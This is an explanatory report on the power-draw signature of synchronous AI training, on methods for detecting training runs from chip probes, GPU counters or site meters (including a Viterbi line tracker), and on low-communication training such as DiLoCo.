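# Low-communication and decentralized AI training and its power signature

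## Why synchronous AI training draws power in a rhythm

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. For the largest models, companies spread this work over tens of thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). In synchronous training, the usual arrangement, all the chips finish a step, combine their results and start the next step together. They draw a lot of power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results, so the whole site's electricity demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The US Department of Energy contrasts this with ordinary data centers, whose demand stays relatively constant.

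The rhythm is a hazard for grid engineers, because a large load that swings at the wrong frequency can set off oscillations in generators and transmission lines. It could also help governments detect undeclared training runs if they agreed to limit large ones. The operator's own logs would be weak evidence, but a power meter on an incoming cable requires no trust in the operator's hardware or staff. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore proposes the meter as a tool for a verifier, an outside party that checks what a computing site is doing. However, the rhythm depends on frequent exchanges, which are rare in low-communication training because groups of chips work alone for many steps between them.

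### The training step

A training step begins with a batch of examples, which for a language model are stretches of text. Each chip (or group of chips, if the model is too big for one) holds a copy of the model and takes a share of the batch. In the forward pass, it runs its examples through the model's layers to produce predictions and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong they were. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. These values together are the gradient.

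At this point every chip has a different gradient, because each has processed different examples. The all-reduce is the exchange that fixes this: every chip contributes its gradient and receives the average. Then comes the optimizer update, in which each chip shifts its parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, with N chips, gradients g₁ to g_N, parameters θ and a small step size η:

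g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

θ_new = θ_old − η · g

All the copies started out equal and all apply the same g, so they stay equal.

A common all-reduce method arranges the chips in a ring, as *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) explains. Each chip cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are chips. It sends a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum along. With four chips, three rounds leave each chip with one piece summed across all four, and three more rounds carry the finished pieces to every chip. A chip that reaches the exchange early idles until the slower ones catch up. No chip can begin the next step until the exchange ends, so the slowest chip determines the speed of the entire run.

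### Why the exchange uses less power

A GPU draws the most power when its arithmetic units are busy, and the forward and backward passes consist mostly of multiplying large matrices. *CompPow* (2026) reports measurements showing that matrix multiplication can push a GPU to its power limit, at which point the chip slows its clock to stay within it. An all-gather, the second half of a ring all-reduce, never reached the limit in those measurements. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a design limit of 700 watts and an idle draw of about 100 watts for NVIDIA's H100, a GPU common in recent training clusters.

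Power drops because the chips stop calculating, whether or not a transfer has just begun. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, drawing on experience at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. A chip can run close to its design limit while it calculates and fall close to its idle level while it waits for the exchange.

Engineers try to shorten the wait by overlapping communication with computation. The gradients for the last layers are ready before the backward pass has finished with the earlier ones, so a chip can start sending some results while it is still computing others. Power rises during this overlap. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) measured a 13-billion-parameter model training on four AMD GPUs and found the highest power spikes where computation and communication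 coincided. Power dips during the part of the exchange that remains after the computation is done. Choukse and colleagues report that most training of this kind still has a significant wait at the end of each step.

Power also varies within the computing phase. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs, in which a finished model trains further on a smaller dataset. The forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one. The longer duration is as expected, since a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication going forward and two coming back. Many runs also repeat this pair of passes several times, adding up the gradients, before each optimizer update, which produces smaller power swings within the larger cycle.

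### Power traces and spectral lines

A power trace is a list of power readings taken at regular intervals, and its sampling rate is the number of readings per second, in hertz (Hz). Five minutes at 20 Hz gives 6,000 readings. A training run's cadence is the number of steps it completes per second, and the trace shows this cadence as a repeating rise and fall in power.

A meter has to take more than two readings per cycle to record the cycle's true frequency. If it reads once a second while the load cycles 0.9 times a second, each reading lands slightly earlier in the cycle than the one before, and the trace shows a false slow wave at 0.1 Hz. Averaging can also hide a cycle completely, as when a meter reports the mean over each full second of a one-second cycle. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from a US national laboratory, finds that standard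 grid instruments follow slow oscillations very well and represent faster ones less accurately, partly because of how often they report.

Any power trace is a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies, and its spectrum shows how strong each wave is. A regularly repeating load produces a narrow peak, called a spectral line, at the frequency of the repetition, while an irregular load spreads its strength over many frequencies. Longer recordings separate frequencies more finely, and five minutes of data is enough to distinguish two waves that differ by about 0.003 Hz.

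### How fast and how deep the swings are

Public recordings of very large training runs are scarce. Most later work relies on one from Choukse and colleagues, who published power readings from a production job on racks of H100 servers. They put the power swings of such jobs at tens or hundreds of megawatts and found that their spectral energy is concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. The megawatt figures apply to jobs at full scale and can't be read off the published curve, which covers only 152 seconds and gives power in relative units.

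Other groups have since analyzed the curve. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, point out that its largest dips come about 22 seconds apart and produce a prominent peak near 0.045 Hz, well below the range that Choukse and colleagues highlight. Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers Coupling Job Scheduling*, traced the curve and calculated that 70% of its variance lies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, so a strong component below 0.1 Hz could still exist. It is unclear what repeats every 22 seconds. It could be the complete training step of a very big job, with shorter exchanges inside it. That would fit the intervals Choukse and colleagues mention, which range from a second or less to tens of seconds depending on the scale of the job. An observer who expects every run to repeat once per second may therefore miss slower rhythms.

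*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) provides a simple two-level waveform for calculations, which Kimpson and colleagues also use. Steps repeat at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. Computing takes up 55 to 80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. The length of a step varies randomly by about 10% from one to the next. Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements and profiling studies because operators do not release recordings of whole facilities.

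For example, a site might run one training step per second, with its chips drawing 100 MW for the 0.7 seconds they spend computing and 70 MW for the other 0.3 seconds. Their power draw would average 91 MW and swing by 30 MW about once a second.

The same example shows what the spectrum looks like. A two-level wave is not smooth, so it also leaves weaker lines at two, three and more times the cadence. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the formula. For a swing of S megawatts from top to bottom, with computing taking a share D of the step, the line at h times the cadence has the amplitude

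A_h = (2S / hπ) · |sin(hπD)|

With S = 30 and D = 0.7, this comes to 15.5 MW at 1 Hz, 9.1 MW at 2 Hz and 2.0 MW at 3 Hz.

The 30% drop is the least certain number in the example. Jensen and colleagues describe an H100 whose power falls by 80% almost instantly, and they estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW at each exchange. Krajacic and colleagues use a drop of 50%. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in which equipment the figures include. GPUs account for only a little more than half of a server's provisioned power, and cooling equipment takes a minute or more to respond, which is far too slow to follow each drop. If GPUs account for half of a site's consumption, an 80% drop in their power reduces the site's total by 40%. Overlapping computation with communication makes the drop smaller still, and equipment that smooths power for the grid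 can remove much of what remains.

The cadence also varies. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested network link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues collect reports from real clusters in which such faults cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift training speed by another 1 or 2%. The spectral line of a real run therefore has some width and drifts over time.

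### Coordination makes the swing deep

Kimpson and colleagues also measured training on a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. It drew about 370 watts, and its power varied by only about 0.4%, or roughly 1.5 watts, in rhythm with the training steps. Each step still had forward and backward passes, but no communication phase, because there were no other GPUs to wait for. Nearly all of the 30% swing comes from the communication phase.

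Even a single server's power draw can dip deeply during training. Chaudhary and colleagues examined earlier measurements of one server with eight H100s training an 8-billion-parameter model. The server spent most of its time near 82% of its design power and about 12% of its time near 25%. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) shows a square-wave power pattern in eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter model, with regular drops in all eight at once.

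The timing of the drops matters as much as their depth. Suppose 10,000 chips each swing by 200 watts. If they move together, the site's power swings by 2 MW. If their timing is independent, the swings mostly cancel, and the total swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 20 kW, a hundredth as much. Chaudhary and colleagues give the variance of total power for a job on B servers, K of which move in lockstep, as proportional to K² + B − K. With 1,000 servers, this expression equals 1,000,000 when all move in lockstep and 1,000 when none do.

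They support this by comparing recordings. In the rack data from Choukse and colleagues, 30% of the variance falls between 0.2 and 1 Hz. In six recordings of fine-tuning on single servers, less than 4% does. This evidence is only suggestive, because the jobs also differed in other ways, and an exchange inside one server is much faster than one across a network.

The shape of the power waveform also depends on how the operator divides the model among chips. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on four H100s in two ways. When each chip held a full copy, the four power traces lined up closely and their sum kept the same waveform. When each chip held a different set of layers, the chips worked in sequence, and total power surged whenever neighboring chips were active at the same time. The cycle was about the same length in both cases.

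### Checkpoints and restarts

Training runs also pause occasionally to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets training resume after a failure. These pauses are much less frequent than those in the regular cadence. Wang and colleagues found that computing largely stopped during each save and power stayed at a steady low level until the save ended. For big clusters, Chaudhary and colleagues assume pauses of 30 seconds to three minutes that recur every ten to twenty minutes. A cycle that long has a frequency near 0.001 Hz, so a five-minute recording may contain one such drop or none.

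Failures and restarts cause similar power swings, but at irregular times. When a chip or network link fails, the other chips stall, and they all restart together once the operator has dealt with the fault. Slower events like these can be very large. In *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, Behr (2026) reports a warning from the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid that demand at a large data center may drop by 300 MW within moments as a phase of training ends, then rise again just as suddenly.

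### Serving users usually leaves no line

Once a model is in use, the same chips can answer requests. For each request, a chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a short burst of high power. It then generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which takes longer and draws less power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs that shift rapidly among these two phases and idling, depending on traffic.

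Serving can make a GPU's power draw vary widely. In measurements by Wang and colleagues, the pattern of arriving requests affected the power trace more than any other factor. Sparse or bursty traffic let the GPU fall idle between requests, which increased its power swing from about 20 watts to about 1,100. These swings usually have no fixed period, because people send requests at irregular times and the replies differ in length. Models generate tokens in steps, but modern serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore model serving as power spread over a broad band of frequencies, with no sharp peak at any one frequency. They based the model on published accounts of how serving software behaves and have not compared it with measured traces.

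Inference can sometimes draw power in a regular rhythm too. Wang and colleagues found this when they kept a server constantly full of requests. A group of requests started together, finished at about the same time and gave way to the next group, so the power pattern repeated at an interval close to the time one request takes. Their setup made this more likely because every reply was exactly 512 tokens long by default, and ordinary conversations are far less uniform. Some commercial work comes closer to those conditions. Kimpson and colleagues name bulk jobs that run a model over a large stock of documents or test questions, and pools of servers that only process prompts under steady load, as legitimate uses that could produce a cycle much like that of training.

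## How observers tell training from other computing by its power draw

Workload classification means deciding from measurements whether a machine is training a model, serving users or doing other computing. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed it among the field's unsolved problems. Researchers had already built classifiers for scientific computing clusters, sometimes using power draw alone. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, reviewed that work and warned that the results may not carry over to the largest AI systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but these also used network and memory measurements, and the operators were not trying to hide anything. According to the same paper, power draw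 alone probably cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Three studies from 2026 give more detailed results, measured at different distances from the chip. The distance determines what an observer can see. A GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but a server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the grid's alternating current, so changes in a whole facility's draw take roughly 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). A meter at the site's entrance can follow a one-second training step, but it misses events inside a chip that last only a few milliseconds. To see those events, a verifier has to measure closer to the hardware, which requires more access or more trust.

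### A current probe on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the cables that feed a single NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU. The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up the changing magnetic field around a cable. It needs no electrical contact and doesn't rely on the chip's software, but it can't detect steady current or variations slower than 34 Hz. A training step that repeats once a second therefore shows up only indirectly, as a regular change in the strength of faster ripples in the current.

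The dataset contains 930 traces, each recorded for five seconds at about ten million readings a second. Of these, 680 come from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times in each of four modes: inference; full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter; low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters; and gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update. The other 250 come from 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including sorting, Fourier transforms, plain matrix multiplication and an idle GPU.

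Gargiulo and Kulp computed 30 features from each trace, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and the fraction of time that the current was quiet. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current. They used the features in two random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first forest separates AI from other work, and the second then separates training from inference. They tested this two-step classifier only on traces from models they had left out of the fitting, and it classified 97% of the traces correctly. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

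The very fast sampling was unnecessary. Almost all of the signal lies below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still 95% with only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second.

The optimizer update is the most distinctive part of training. In the matrix multiplications of the forward and backward passes, a chip uses each number it fetches from memory many times. In the update, it fetches each parameter and its gradient, usually with some running averages of past gradients, does a little arithmetic and writes the results back. Its arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for memory. In the traces, this appears as a brief, deep dip in the current, with the remaining signal mostly at low frequencies. Idle moments also produce a dip, but theirs is dominated by high-frequency noise, including a tone at 500 kHz, so observers can use the spectrum to tell the two apart. Inference has no optimizer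 update because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

Unlike the deep swing in a cluster's total power, this mark does not depend on communication between GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded it on a single GPU working alone.

All their recordings come from one card, so it is unclear how well the method works on other hardware. The inference recordings contain only prompt processing, so the 97% figure does not cover token generation, which depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

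Later recordings show how much the choice of examples can matter. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran a small language model on an H200 with the same kind of probe and applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one fitted to the ordinary recordings labeled 2.4% of the prompt-processing windows as training, while the one fitted to those recordings plus examples of disguised training labeled all of them that way. As Kimpson points out, a verifier couldn't have predicted either result from the classifiers themselves. Some of the errors may come from the setup, since the new model was far smaller and the sampling slower. But when Kimpson fitted a classifier of the same design to data that included this prompt processing, it mislabeled only 4% of those windows. A verifier can't assume that a published accuracy will hold for a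 kind of work missing from the examples.

Access is a more practical obstacle, because the probe has to sit inside the server, on the power supply of the chip it monitors. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

### The chip's own counters

GPUs also report their own power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters from NVIDIA's management software once a second. The counters give the chip's power draw, its temperature, the amount of memory in use, how busy the processor and memory are, two clock speeds, and the data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. They reveal nothing about the content of the model or its training data, which should make monitoring easier for companies to accept. Reading them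 does not measurably slow the chip.

This dataset is much more varied than the one from the current probe. It has 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, on machines with up to eight GPUs. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference, mostly with language models. The other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling.

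One reading a second is too slow to follow a cadence near 1 Hz, so the classifier can't rely on detecting individual steps. Rahman and Tajdari instead computed 166 features from each window of readings, including the average and spread of every counter, how closely each reading resembles those a few seconds earlier, and how memory use changes. They used these features in a random forest that classified only whether the GPU was training. With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. Cutting the window to five seconds made almost no difference.

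A false-alarm rate of 3% is still high for continuous monitoring. If that rate held at a site with 10,000 GPUs that never train, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them in every window. The classifier outputs a probability, so a verifier could require a higher probability before acting, but would then miss more training.

Observers need to track changes over time, because a snapshot of how hard a chip is working can be very misleading. Rahman and Tajdari tested this using arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. Of the 286 deliberately difficult non-training setups they ran on an H100, 101 fell inside the range for training. Prompt processing with a language model could match training almost exactly. The version of the classifier they propose to deploy therefore has two stages, and the stage that separates training from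 inference ignores the absolute levels of power and memory and uses only patterns over time.

They also tested the classifier on unfamiliar hardware. When they fitted it to eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% every time. Fitting to a single GPU model was much less reliable, and classifiers fitted to consumer cards often did worse than chance on data-center ones. The 99% figure probably overstates somewhat how well the method works on new hardware, because many of the programs in the test had also run on the GPU models used for fitting.

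The bigger problem is that software on the operator's own machines reads the counters, and an operator who controls that software could report false values. Gargiulo and Kulp give this as the main reason to prefer an external probe. Rahman and Tajdari agree that their result holds only if the readings are genuine. They call for hardware that protects the counters from tampering, a cryptographic signature on the data, and a check that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that such protected counters and monitoring software do not exist yet. The problem is smaller when a cloud company monitors its own customers, because a customer who rents a GPU controls neither the hardware nor the operating system underneath.

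An outside meter can check at least one of the nine counters. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a meter and compared its readings with the power that the GPU reported. Over about an hour of ordinary workloads, the best-fitting line was

wall power = 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 W

The rest of the computer draws the 76 watts. Reported power rose and fell almost one for one with real power, with a typical error of 38 watts. The test covered one desktop machine, and a server with eight GPUs and its own fans would need a separate calibration.

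### A meter on the whole site

A meter on the incoming cable avoids these problems of access and trust. It measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips, so brief dips on individual chips can't be distinguished. But the rhythm of a synchronized training run remains visible, and Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for it.

A test for a sharp peak at one frequency can miss a real training run because the run's cadence drifts. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a line tracker, a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy to find faint tones whose frequency drifts. The tracker subtracts the average from five minutes of power readings, then proceeds as follows.

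1. It cuts the trace into frames of 16 seconds. Each frame overlaps the previous one by half, so a new frame starts every eight seconds and five minutes give 36 frames.

2. It computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame separates frequencies that are 1/16 Hz (0.0625 Hz) apart. The tracker searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, a band that contains 23 of these frequency steps, or bins.

3. It compares each bin with the rest of its frame. If S(k, j) is the power in bin k of frame j, and M(j) is the median power over the band in that frame, the contrast of the bin is

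L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, and a bin with ten times the median power has a contrast of 2.3. Each frame has its own median, so a gradual change in the site's consumption does not look like a line.

4. It searches for the best slowly moving path. A path picks one bin in every frame, k₁ in the first, k₂ in the second and so on. It earns the contrast of every bin it visits and pays a penalty λ for each bin it moves between one frame and the next. The score V is that of the best possible path, averaged over the N frames:

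V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ · Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1.

5. It compares V with a threshold and reports training if V is higher. They set the threshold so that only 1% of traces without a main training run exceed it.

With 23 bins and 36 frames, there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one exactly by keeping, for each bin in a frame, only the best path that ends there. It can discard the others because the best full path through a bin starts with the best path to that bin. Each new frame takes 23 × 23 comparisons, so the whole trace takes fewer than 20,000.

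The penalty separates a drifting line from noise. Suppose a line has 20 times the median power in every frame. If it stays in one bin, V is ln 20, or 3.0. If it moves by one bin in every frame, the path incurs 35 penalties over the 36 frames, and V is still about 2.0. Noise also has peaks, but they jump around the band, so a path that follows them loses more from penalties than it gains from the peaks. In one simulated trace of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

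### How well the tracker works, and with what meter

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings of a real facility, so they tested the tracker on simulated ones. For training, they used the two-level waveform from Ko and Zhu and added a slow drift to its cadence. One main job uses 90% of the simulated site's peak computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs use the rest. The main job is training in half of the traces and inference in the other half, with similar small jobs in the background. The tracker must therefore find the main run's line among several weaker ones.

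They deliberately gave their broadband inference load more power in the search band than training has. This should make the test harder than many real cases, because fluctuations from separate inference servers would partly cancel each other out.

On single five-minute traces, with a 1% false alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the cadence was steady or drifted with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 Hz. It still detected 96% at 1.5 Hz, a drift as large as the cadence itself. A simpler test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues also computed the performance of a near-ideal test that is given the spectra of both kinds of site in advance. That test detected every run, so the tracker uses nearly all of the available information.

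Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in practice. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a site that only serves users would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by accumulating evidence over many windows. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no main training run, and calculate p, roughly the share of those that score at least as high. The window then contributes a factor

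e = 1 / (2√p)

and the verifier multiplies the factors together as the day goes on. Without a main training run, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average factor is exactly 1. The product then has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 1,000, which is where the verifier raises the alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this happened three times. A window that scores above all 5,000 comparison windows contributes a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm after ten minutes. The guarantee assumes that the windows are independent of each other, and at a real site, a piece of equipment that runs for weeks could cause the same false alarm again and again.

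A modest meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second and to 32% when each reading averaged over a full second. Two readings a second are only just enough, and they work only because a cadence above 1 Hz then appears as a false line at a lower frequency, which the tracker finds just as easily. Many instruments filter out frequencies that are too fast for them, and with such a meter the verifier would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. The verifier would also need to check at each site that the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter lets the cadence through.

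Some of that equipment exists to protect the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, a US utility, limits oscillations in a data center's load at its grid connection to 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A site that swings between 70 and 100 MW once a second, with a 15.5 MW line at 1 Hz, would exceed that limit and have to smooth its load. A line just under the limit would still be far larger than the noise of an ordinary meter, if that noise is about 0.5% of the average reading, as Kimpson and colleagues assume.

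All three teams also tried their detectors on disguised training and caught most of it, with clearly lower detection rates in the hardest cases.

### Regular loads that are not training

The tracker looks for a persistent, slowly drifting rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model. They gave the verifier better tools than the tracker alone, with eight features of the trace and three methods of combining them. Two of the loads closely resemble training. One computes gradients but never updates the model, and the other runs complete training steps but discards the results. The other three are a non-AI program that runs in a loop, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches back and forth. Every method labeled each load as training in at least 97% of the traces.

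Even a better algorithm could not always tell training from other computing by power draw alone. If two loads draw power in exactly the same way, any detector that sees only the power will give the same result for both. A detection at the site meter therefore gives a verifier a reason to ask what the site is running, but the verifier needs other evidence to find out.

Equipment can cause the same confusion. Kimpson and colleagues measured an A100 whose power management produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, inside the search band, whenever its load varied. This is probably a minor problem at a large site, because the controllers on separate cards are not synchronized and their swings should mostly cancel. Other equipment can affect a whole site at once. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an oscillation of almost 15 Hz that the utility Dominion observed for about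 two hours in an area with many data centers. The owner of one facility traced it to that facility's backup power units. The oscillation was well above the tracker's band, but it shows that a data center can produce a strong regular signal unrelated to its computing.

Gravitational-wave researchers have the same problem with their instruments, so they keep a catalog of known false lines. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier keep one for each facility. Somebody would first have to study the site's equipment, which requires the kind of access that metering the incoming cable was meant to avoid.

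### Where the facility result applies

The most serious limitation is that the data are simulated. The threshold depends on the simulated inference load, so the 1% false-alarm rate holds only if real sites resemble the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier should set the threshold from recordings of the actual facility when it is known to be free of training. They also plan to use an external meter to record several GPUs training together, but they do not yet have the hardware. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* concludes that outsiders can't confirm what real facilities look like without data that operators keep private.

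A detected line also gives little information about scale. An agreement might permit fine-tuning or small training runs, which leave lines of their own, and the tracker can't tell which run a line belongs to or how large that run is. Total energy use gives only a rough idea of scale. Kimpson and colleagues found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computation, because the energy a calculation uses varies so widely.

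The band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz may also be too narrow for the biggest runs. The recording from Choukse and colleagues has 22-second cycles, which are longer than the tracker's 16-second frames. It also has plenty of energy at higher frequencies, so the tracker might still find a line there, though nobody appears to have tried. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but would then need longer recordings to have enough frames to follow.

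Finally, Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to synchronous training.

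## Training with rare synchronization: DiLoCo and its variants

In low-communication training, each worker (a group of well-connected chips with its own copy of the model) trains alone for many steps. The workers then merge their changes and start again from a common model. The copies therefore differ between merges, whereas synchronous training keeps them identical. Most current low-communication methods derive from DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

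### Federated averaging and local SGD

The basic idea is much older than large language models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1993 paper on training neural networks in parallel and lists several later reinventions. One of these is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017 as a way to train a model on many phones without collecting their owners' data. A server sends the current model to the phones, each phone trains its copy for several steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting parameters.

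Local SGD is the same procedure with a different purpose. Each worker takes several steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the simplest optimizer update, before the workers average their parameters. Stich proved in 2018 that the method converges, and presented it as a way to reduce communication when one organization owns all the machines.

Plain averaging did not work well on larger problems. A 2021 study of image classifiers by Ortiz and colleagues concluded that local SGD "encounters challenges at scale", for example with 16 or more workers. In the same year, Reddi and colleagues offered an improvement called FedOpt, a framework that uses two optimizers. The inner optimizer controls each worker's own steps. The outer one treats the workers' average change as if it were a gradient and sets how far the shared model moves.

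*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted this framework to language models. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for such models, for the inner steps and Nesterov momentum for the outer ones. Each worker takes hundreds of inner steps between synchronizations. An earlier method with the same outer optimizer had trained a very small language model on two workers that synchronized every 20 steps.

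### How a round of DiLoCo works

A DiLoCo run has M workers, each with its own share of the training data. They repeat the following round until training ends.

1. Every worker copies the shared parameters, θ_old.

2. Every worker takes H inner steps on its own data. These are ordinary training steps with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size of each parameter's change. The workers do not communicate with each other during this time. If a worker consists of many chips, those chips still need an all-reduce among themselves at every inner step.

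3. Every worker subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. For worker i, this gives

Δ_i = θ_old − θ_i

4. The workers exchange these differences and average them:

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M

5. The outer step applies the average to the shared parameters. Nesterov momentum keeps a running total v of past averages, so changes that persist from round to round build up:

v_new = β · v_old + Δ

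θ_new = θ_old − α · (Δ + β · v_new)

Douillard and colleagues set the outer step size α to 0.7 and the momentum β to 0.9. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two workers finish their inner steps with 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. In the first round of DiLoCo, v is 0.08 and the parameter moves by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or 0.106, to 0.894, which is further than either worker moved it. If every later round returned the same average difference, the outer step would grow towards seven times that difference. In practice, much of the change varies in direction between rounds and cancels out in v.

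Older methods are special cases of this procedure. With α = 1 and β = 0, the outer step is plain averaging. If H is also 1 and the inner optimizer is SGD, the result is ordinary synchronous training.

The workers exchange only the differences in parameters. Each keeps its own AdamW averages from round to round. Douillard and colleagues tried exchanging those too, which tripled the traffic without improving the model significantly.

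### How much traffic it saves

For a model with P parameters at b bytes each, one exchange carries P × b bytes, so the average traffic per inner step is

P × b / H

For a model with a billion parameters at 2 bytes each, each synchronization exchanges 2 GB. Synchronous training does this at every step, while DiLoCo with H = 500 does it once every 500 steps, an average of 4 MB per step. At one step per second, the average falls from 16 gigabits per second, which calls for data-center networking, to 32 megabits per second, which many home connections can handle.

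The real figures are somewhat higher, because most ways of computing an average send some data more than once. In a ring all-reduce among eight workers, each worker sends 14 pieces that are each an eighth of the model, or 3.5 GB in total. Synchronous training has the same overhead, so the ratio of 500 stays the same.

An average also does not show the burst of traffic at the end of each round. Sending 2 GB over a 1 Gbit/s link takes 16 seconds, and in the original DiLoCo the workers wait for the exchange to finish. If each round has 500 seconds of computing, the workers spend about 3% of the time waiting. A model ten times larger would need 160 seconds on the same link.

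### The original experiment

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on C4, a large collection of web text, with models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters. The leading models in 2023 were about a thousand times larger. The main experiment used the 150-million-parameter model. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight workers trained it for another 64,000 steps with H = 500, or 128 rounds. Each worker saw a different kind of text, which should make training harder than if each had a random share of the data.

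The measure of quality was perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 15 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute and data | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 0 | 16.23 |
| Synchronous, with batches eight times larger | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
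| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 0 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than synchronous training with the same compute and 500 times less communication. Part of this advantage evidently comes from the outer momentum, which the synchronous run in the table did not have. Douillard and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single worker, and it still beat ordinary training. The last row of the table shows that the same compute produces a better model when the steps run one after another instead of in parallel, but training takes eight times as long.

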